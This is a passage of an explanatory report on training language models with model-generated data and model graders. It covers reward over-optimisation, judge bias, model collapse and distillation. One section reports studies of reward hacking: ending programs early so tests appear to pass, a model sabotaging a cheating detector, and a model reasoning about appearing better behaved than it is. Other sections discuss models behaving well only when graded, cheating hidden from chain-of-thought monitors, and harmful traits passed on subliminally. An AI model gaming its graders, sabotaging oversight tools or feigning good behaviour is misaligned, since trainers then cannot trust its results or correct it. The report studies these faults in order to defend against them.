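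Sharpening is any training that moves a model towards answers in which it is already more confident. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Putting this into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1. This raises the 36% answer to about 78%, but it doesn't make any new answers possible.

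Sharpening helps only if the answers a model is more confident in are more likely to be correct. This was often the case in Huang and colleagues' tests. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. For many combinations of seven models and six tasks, this worked better than taking the most likely token at each step. If the most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more consistently wrong, as happens when a majority of attempts agree on a mistake.

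Good answers also have to appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues call this condition coverage and prove that fine-tuning on the best samples works when the starting model has enough coverage. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in a batch of 50 only about 5% of the time. In their theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can work without coverage.

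### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Verifiable rewards replace the model's confidence with a real check, so they could do more than sharpen. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether they do, and most of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

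1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two invented problems show how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem. They conclude that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones.

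Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the grade-school test problems it solved least often. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one of its arguments was valid. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though the researchers checked this on only two competition problems. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions did improve across the whole range of k.

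Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later questioned what a falling pass@256 proves in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They note that a model typically makes only eight attempts per problem during training. One success in eight suggests a success rate of 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. In their own run, going through the training problems 20 times instead of 5 raised average pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

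Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is the best direct evidence that the boundary can move. But a model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has about a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the new solutions are probably ones the base model could already find, but that the first 256 attempts missed.

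Protecting rare solutions may matter as much as finding new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method for protecting rare solutions. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary training came from retaining the ability to solve problems that the base model could occasionally solve. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran three rounds in which they gave each model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised the five models' average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues present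 this as an answer to Yue and colleagues, but the teacher's solutions are outside information, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' conclusion quite well.

The two sides may also define "new ability" differently. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long problems become solvable when each single step becomes more reliable. If a proof needs 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 8% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, yet the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

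Pass@k measures a model's outputs, but Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside one. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, they examined 13 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model from a single training run. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of mistake, with no trend over training. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the model improved without representing mistakes any more clearly.

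Bangera and Gupta take this as support for sharpening, but their earliest version had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they can't tell what the model knew before that training. Pass@256 also rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues reported, but this is a difference of three problems out of 128.

On this evidence, ordinary training with verifiable rewards mainly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, and often loses some rare solutions. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that this training cannot add abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a consensus that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Most of the experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they don't show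 what much longer training on new problems would do.

### Logic puzzles with and without the answers

A model with no outside check has to rely on its own verdicts. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how close this comes to training with correct answers. They used puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. Each puzzle has a single known solution, and adding people makes it harder.

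In the basic method, one of Google's Gemma 3 models wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers labelled a solution right or wrong if a large enough share of its verdicts agreed, and dropped it otherwise. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the solutions it had judged right. In a second method, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and each training pair consisted of a rejected solution and its approved revision. The training puzzles had two or three people and the test puzzles had up to eight. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

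| Parameters | Before training | Own verdicts, best threshold | Own feedback and revision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Qi and colleagues report that the middle model gained 31.2% in relative terms from its own verdicts. The smallest model's gain is doubtful, because it improved at only one of the four agreement thresholds the researchers tried and got worse at the other three. They also write that the largest model reached 98.5% of the performance of training with correct answers, but this figure includes what the model could already do before training. Correct answers added 6.1 points and the model's own feedback added 5.3, or 87% as much, which is still a strong result.

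To find out why a gap remained, Qi and colleagues tested the checkers on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right solutions and 21 of the wrong ones, and the smallest model accepted 16 and 15. The a/b ratios in the filtering formula were therefore only 1.24 and 1.07.

DPO also learns from the rejected solutions, so rejecting a right one does harm. If one of two solutions is right and the checker accepts exactly one of them, these rates imply that the 4-billion-parameter model picks the right one about 60% of the time and the smallest model about 52%, which is close to chance. After one round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, which raises its rate of picking the right one to about 88%. These numbers are rough because they come from so few solutions, but they fit the test results.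 Revision also introduced errors. When this model revised 100 solutions once, it corrected 27 wrong ones but made 12 right ones wrong.

Repeating the basic method brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 43.3% and then 44.1%. Moving from easier to harder puzzles brought it to 44.8%, but using correct answers in the second stage brought it to 53.3%. Over the three rounds, the model's pass@32 barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%, as expected from sharpening.

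The method worked less well with other questions and another model. The same model gained 1.6 points on one mathematics test and lost 0.2 on another after training on open-ended mathematical and scientific questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 17.3% to 19.4% on the puzzles, compared with 30.6% when trained on correct answers. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model can gain from its own judgments.

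### Model collapse

Repeated training on unchecked model output can destroy what a model had learned. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) explain that generated text seldom contains the rarest material, so each new model is trained on less of it. For example, a word that makes up 1 in 200 words is missing from a sample of 100 words about 61% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it.

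A bell curve, or Gaussian, gives a numerical example of the same loss. We can draw 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat with the new curve. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so each fitted variance is, on average, 99/100 of the previous curve's variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

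A typical run loses even more variance. A few runs in which the variance stays large raise the expected value, while the median is only about 13% of the starting variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, but the random errors still multiply from one generation to the next, and the median still falls to a little over a third. The centre of the curve also drifts, because nothing pulls it back to where it started.

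The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. Suppose each generation adds 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones. In generation t, the new numbers make up 1/t of the total, so their random error shifts the estimated mean by only 1/t as much as it would alone, and adds 1/t² as much variance to the estimate. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the variance of the estimate stays below about 1.64 times what it was after the first generation, however many follow. If each generation replaced the last and the spread stayed fixed, every generation would add as much variance as the first. Vu and colleagues cite a claim by Apratim Dey and David Donoho that the π²/6 bound holds for all models, though most of the results on keeping the data come from small ones.

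In practice, developers appear to keep old training data more often than they replace it. Vu and colleagues reviewed company disclosures about the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers reuse older collections and add new web pages. They think the most realistic assumption is that developers accumulate data and then train on a limited selection of it. There is little evidence after 2023, when most companies stopped describing their training data.

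The collapse experiments also left the model's output unfiltered, whereas developers who use synthetic data after pretraining usually filter it with programs, judges or reward models. Song and colleagues cite work in which a reliable checker helped to prevent collapse, and the filtering formula shows why such a checker can protect accuracy. It doesn't protect variety in the same way. Even if it approves a common solution and a rare one equally, chance can remove the rare one over several generations, much as pass@256 falls in training with verifiable rewards. R-Zero is closer to the conditions for collapse because it filters only by the model's agreement with itself, and its solver eventually got worse.

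New web pages contain the output of many different models. Vu and colleagues studied this case with a mathematical model based on linear regression and with experiments on language models. They found that a model can learn information from another model's output that its own data lacked, but the models also became more alike on the tasks they shared.

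## What happens when the grader is wrong?

Every grader makes mistakes. How much harm they do depends mainly on whether they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

Suppose a grader checks answers to 17 × 24 and gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.2. The random mistakes cancel out over many attempts, so the policy still learns in the same direction, but more slowly because the difference in reward is 0.6 instead of 1.

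Another grader is nearly always right, but it passes any answer that ends with "checked twice". If the policy's average reward is 0.4, a wrong answer with this ending gets a reward of 1, which is 0.6 above average, the same as a right answer. The ending works on every problem, so training reinforces it more consistently than any method of multiplying. Once every attempt ends this way, every reward equals the average, so the updates stop and the rewards give no sign of the problem.

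### The over-optimisation curve

A learned reward model has many small faults of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against them. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced people as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

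The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This moves the output away from the starting model by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where the starting model scores 0. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's faults eat into it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so all that selection has produced answers no better than the starting model's.

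These constants are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. With a less reliable reward model, the peak comes much sooner. At β = 0.25, it is at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. The researchers had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, so the run with 60,000 answers tested its predictions beyond that data.

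For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d). On this curve, the true reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

Random error that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall by itself. Gao and colleagues considered a score that equals the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a bell curve and vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but choosing higher-scoring answers still improves the true quality. For the true quality to fall, the errors must follow a different distribution or depend systematically on the answers.

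More comparisons and larger reward models raised the gold score. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

The problem also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect.

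Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. They derived, and then confirmed with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding about 2.3 to K, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The law kept the same form when the researchers made the labels noisy, which fits the idea that random mistakes are the less harmful kind.

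In both studies, the gold standard was also a model. The curves show what happens when a small model stands in for a large one, but they can't reveal faults that both models share.

### What judge models get wrong

Judge models have some systematic faults that researchers can measure directly, such as a preference for their own answers. A judge may also rate its own answer highly because it is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with separate gold judgements of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of that answer. On a set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote an answer did little to prevent this preference, and revealing the names reduced it by about 8%.

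AI judges can still favor their own answers when they grade with a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on health questions with detailed criteria. The small Gemma-4B model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was smaller for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

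Judges also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, though no judge assessed its own answers. The study measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Looking only at how much each judge favoured its own family over others made Qwen seem biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, because that measure mixes bias with quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

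Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Allowing for this difference shrank the measured effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity causes it.

The order of the answers mattered even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55% of cases, more than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Trainers can cancel a pure order effect by showing the judge every pair in both orders, but then they learn nothing from the pairs where the verdict changes.

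A judge's bias of a few percentage points can greatly change a policy trained on its choices. Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers and picks the one in its own family's style 57% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on these choices scores that style about 0.28 higher. With β = 0.1 in the training penalty, the best policy then uses the favoured style about 17 times as often as the other.

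A judge's bias can also come from the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of two small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. Their leakage score measures how far a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of two judges' ratings of that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

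The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with the other. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, so the effect is common but not universal. When the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the data, the score was 8.9% for a closely related version and 2.8% for an older one. Training by DPO on the large models' preferences also produced much less leakage (5.2%) than fine-tuning on their answers.

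The judges usually did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. A simple classifier matched answers to the right student 82% of the time, so the answers did contain identifying traces. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini. Telling a judge to be impartial is unlikely to help much, because it doesn't detect when it is being partial.

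### Why a second judge adds so little

A second model is most useful as a check on the grader when the two make different mistakes, but models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A judge therefore tends to overrate weaker models, because it accepts mistakes it would have made itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when it doesn't know the answer.

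A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine leading models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

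| Number of judges | Worth if independent | Worth at a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 |

Suppose two judges are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat 30% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.391, it would repeat about 57%. In Kohli's test, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, because they can't recover information that none of the judges supplied.

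More variety among the judges helps, up to a point. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels shop products, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, the *SynthAVE* panel clearly outperformed any individual judge. A panel can therefore be useful, but its size is a poor measure of its reliability.

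These studies measured agreement on a fixed set of answers. Training is probably a harder test, because the policy moves towards whatever the panel overrates. A policy that exploits one judge's mistake loses the other judges' votes, but it loses none if all the judges make the same mistake.

### When agreement becomes the goal

Majority voting is an extreme case, since the judges are all copies of the policy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way. The model answered each problem 32 times, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

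At first this worked well. When trained on two of the three problem sets and tested on separate competition problems, the model matched the best results of training with correct answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers. With each training set, the model at its best solved roughly twice as many test problems as the starting model.

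The vote works because right answers match each other and mistakes usually don't. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread over ten different mistakes, the right answer wins even though most attempts are wrong. The vote fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer, as in the R-Zero example. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on such a reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

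After 400 to 600 steps of training on DAPO, accuracy collapsed just as the reward and the divergence from the starting model jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Shafayat and colleagues' rule rewarded agreement, so 32 identical answers always earned full reward. Solving every problem would earn the same reward, but giving one fixed answer is far easier to learn. In model collapse, models lose variety through chance in sampling, whereas this model lost it because the reward favoured identical answers.

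Training on easier problems delayed the collapse. When the researchers kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model continued to improve over three passes through the data and came close to the performance of a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. They could identify the easier problems without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how strongly the model's own answers agreed. Taking the votes from the starting model and never updating them also made training stable, and gave similar results. The model can then no longer change the labels by changing its answers, so giving the same answer every time gets no reward on most problems.

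*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when such training can replace a real check. It cites work in which the gains came from rewards unrelated to correctness or from test problems the model had already seen in pretraining.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A policy that exploits its grader does its task badly, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that the damage can spread much further. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. One trick is to end the program early with a success signal, so that the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training, choosing tasks they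 knew were open to such tricks.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it also got worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour, which it had not been trained to do. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in roughly half of its answers about how to appear better behaved than it was. It also cooperated with fictional malicious users.

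MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text that cheating goes with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating strengthened the rest. In a further experiment that supports this, they added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They call this technique inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

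Preventing the cheating also worked. Ordinary safety training was less reliable. After training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but not when it acted as an agent. More varied safety training fixed this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) likewise concludes that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is designed.

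The study shows that real training tasks, together with some knowledge of how to cheat, are enough to produce the effect. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers told the model about the tricks and selected tasks where those tricks would work, and many of the tests of misbehaviour were artificial.

### Does feedback from models amplify their faults?

These results seem to support a general argument against letting models train models. A model has some faults of character or judgement. If it writes its own training examples or grades its own answers, it will tend to favour those faults, and they will be stronger in the next version. Each round then starts from a worse model, with no person checking the results.

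The filtering formula shows when this is true. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are flattering at the expense of accuracy. If the grader accepts 90% of these and 60% of the honest ones, the ratio of flattering to honest answers grows by half in each round. After five rounds, assuming the model reproduces exactly what passes, 29% of its answers are flattering. If the two acceptance rates are swapped, the share falls to 0.7%. A fault therefore spreads if the grader accepts faulty answers more often than good ones, and shrinks if it accepts them less often. A grader can therefore reduce a fault in the model even if its own writing has the same fault.

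Both cases occur. In *Constitutional AI*, the model's revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the answers grew much longer, as one would expect if the judge favoured length.

The grader's acceptance rates also change as training proceeds. Suppose 4% of answers contain obvious flattery, which the grader always rejects, and 1% contain subtle flattery, which it always accepts. The first round removes the obvious kind, and the total drops from 5% to about 1%. Later rounds remove nothing, because the grader accepts all the flattery that remains. If it accepts subtle flattery slightly more often than honest answers, the share of flattering answers then rises again. Early success is therefore weak evidence about later rounds, and trainers have to measure the grader again on the policy's newest answers.

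The most serious case is a model that behaves well only because it is being graded. Its answers during training look the same as a well-behaved model's, so the grader accepts both equally often and filtering has no effect on the fault. Finding the fault requires evidence from outside the graded answers, such as tests in unfamiliar situations or a record of the model's reasoning.

### Defending the grader

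New human labels are most useful for the kinds of answers the policy has only recently started to give, since the old reward model is most likely to score those wrongly. Trainers can have people compare the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and then continue training the policy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

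Even a few human labels can reduce a known bias. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged, where one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer than wrongly rejected it. This difference was 17.8 at first and 18.3 after they added a warning about the bias to GPT-4's prompt. It fell to 7.3 when they adjusted GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples.

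Held-out tests with known answers show trainers when to stop, though they don't improve the grader. In the majority-vote experiment, Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170, and kept the version of the model that did best on them. This version was also close to the best on every other test, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same training step on all of them. A test becomes less useful each time trainers use it to choose between versions, because picking the best of many models by one test score is a form of best-of-n selection and favours models that benefit from the test's errors.

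Combining several reward models can also reduce over-optimisation. A cautious trainer might use the lowest of their scores, so that an answer has to score well on all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining models helps, but it can't correct faults that all the models share, so using different kinds of graders is more promising. A program that runs code and a judge that reads it are less likely to make the same mistake than two language models.

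Another defence is to limit what the grader can see, as in deliberative alignment, where the judge saw only the answers. As of September 2026, OpenAI says it avoids showing automated graders the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) during reinforcement learning. This reasoning often reveals cheating, and if grading taught the model to hide the cheating, people would lose one of their best ways to notice it. This protection is incomplete because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers can still change how the model reasons.

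Developers can easily let a grader read the chain of thought by accident. OpenAI found that this had happened during the training of several recent models. After investigating, it was less concerned about these cases, but it still expects that enough training of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside organization, examined the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

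## What does a student model inherit from its teacher?

A student model learns to produce what its teacher would have produced, so a teacher influences it more directly than a grader, which only judges its outputs. Developers call this kind of training distillation, and use it to fit a large model's abilities into a smaller, cheaper one or to pass on a particular skill. But the student can also acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on, sometimes from text that shows no sign of them.

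### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Suppose a vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The animal on the sofa is a". The last two rows show how far one gradient step, with a step size of 1, moves the student's score for each word.

| | cat | dog | bus |
|---|---|---|---|
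| Teacher's probability | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Student's probability before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Change in score, if the student sees only the chosen word "cat" | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Change in score, if it sees all three probabilities | +0.37 | −0.05 | −0.31 |

A student trained only on the word "cat" treats "dog" and "bus" as equally wrong. Training on the teacher's full probabilities pushes "bus" down about six times as hard as "dog", so a single example shows that "dog" was a reasonable answer. Training on many words sampled from the teacher would have the same effect on average, but "bus" comes up only once in 50 samples, so the student would need hundreds of them to learn how unlikely it is.

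The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(w) log(q(w)/p(w)),

where q is the teacher's probability for word w and p is the student's. It is 0.41 in this example and falls to zero when the two agree. Trainers often raise the temperature τ, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. With τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 56%, 35% and 9%, so the unlikely words have more influence on the student.

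### Learning from text, with or without the teacher's corrections

Many developers have only the teacher's text, because companies that sell access to a model don't usually return its full probabilities. These developers fine-tune the student on that text as if a person had written it. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* says that models now write better example answers than most people can provide at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. The datasets have grown accordingly, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca, a well-known set from 2023, to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples from 2025.

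Much of what a student model inherits from its teacher is intended. The student learns mathematics or programming from worked solutions, and it learns when to refuse and how to explain a refusal from revised answers like those in *Constitutional AI*. It also picks up the teacher's style, which is why a simple classifier in the preference leakage study could tell which student wrote an answer.

A student that learns only from the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If the teacher always writes 17 × 4 = 68, no example shows the student what to do after writing 58, so one wrong token can lead to another. Lambert cites an analysis of imitation learning in which the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, though he warns that the analysis applies to language models only by analogy.

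On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher grade each token. For a token a, the student receives the signal

log(teacher's probability of a) − log(student's probability of a).

In the three-word example, the signal is +0.74 for "cat" and −2.8 for "bus". Cursor's hint method uses the same formula, with a copy of the model that is given the hint as the teacher. The signal's average over the student's own tokens is the negative of the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q). The ordinary divergence mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to words the teacher rates as likely, while the reverse divergence penalises it for using words the teacher rates as unlikely. The reverse divergence suits a small student, which can't reproduce everything the teacher might generate.

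Lambert names Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. For MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the developers first trained specialist models, then used them together to teach the final model. All of these models are openly available, as is Olmo 3, which also learned from other models' answers. Lambert adds that laboratories often train a large internal model partly to teach the ones they release.

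### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

In the standard experiment, the teacher receives a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love owls". The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. After fine-tuning, it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

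Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model anyone can download. Before training, 9.5% of its answers to questions about animals mentioned cats. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher that favored cats, 39.0% did. With a teacher that favored owls and the same settings, the rate for owls rose from 1.3% to 10.9%. The researchers found almost no effect in Llama 3.1.

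Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so researchers also train control students on lists from a model without the preference being studied. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that these control students lose as much general language ability as the other students but don't acquire the preference.

Harmful traits can pass to students in the same way. According to Nature Asia, the journal's regional press service, the original study also used a teacher that had learned to behave badly. Its students gave harmful answers even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

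The original team found that the effect depended on the base model. A preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why the base model matters. Tang and colleagues summarise it this way: if a student and its teacher start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

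A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a student can inherit a preference it was never trained on. The model's liking for owls is a, its answer to a number question is a + b, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number answer to 0.1. The student starts from the same point and is trained only to answer the number question with 0.1. Both parameters affect that answer equally, so a gradient step raises each to 0.05. The student now gives the same number answer as the teacher and has half of the teacher's liking for owls.

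In general, let Δ be the teacher's small change in parameters, and let J be the matrix of slopes that says how the outputs on the number questions respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, the student's gradient step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is proportional to

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

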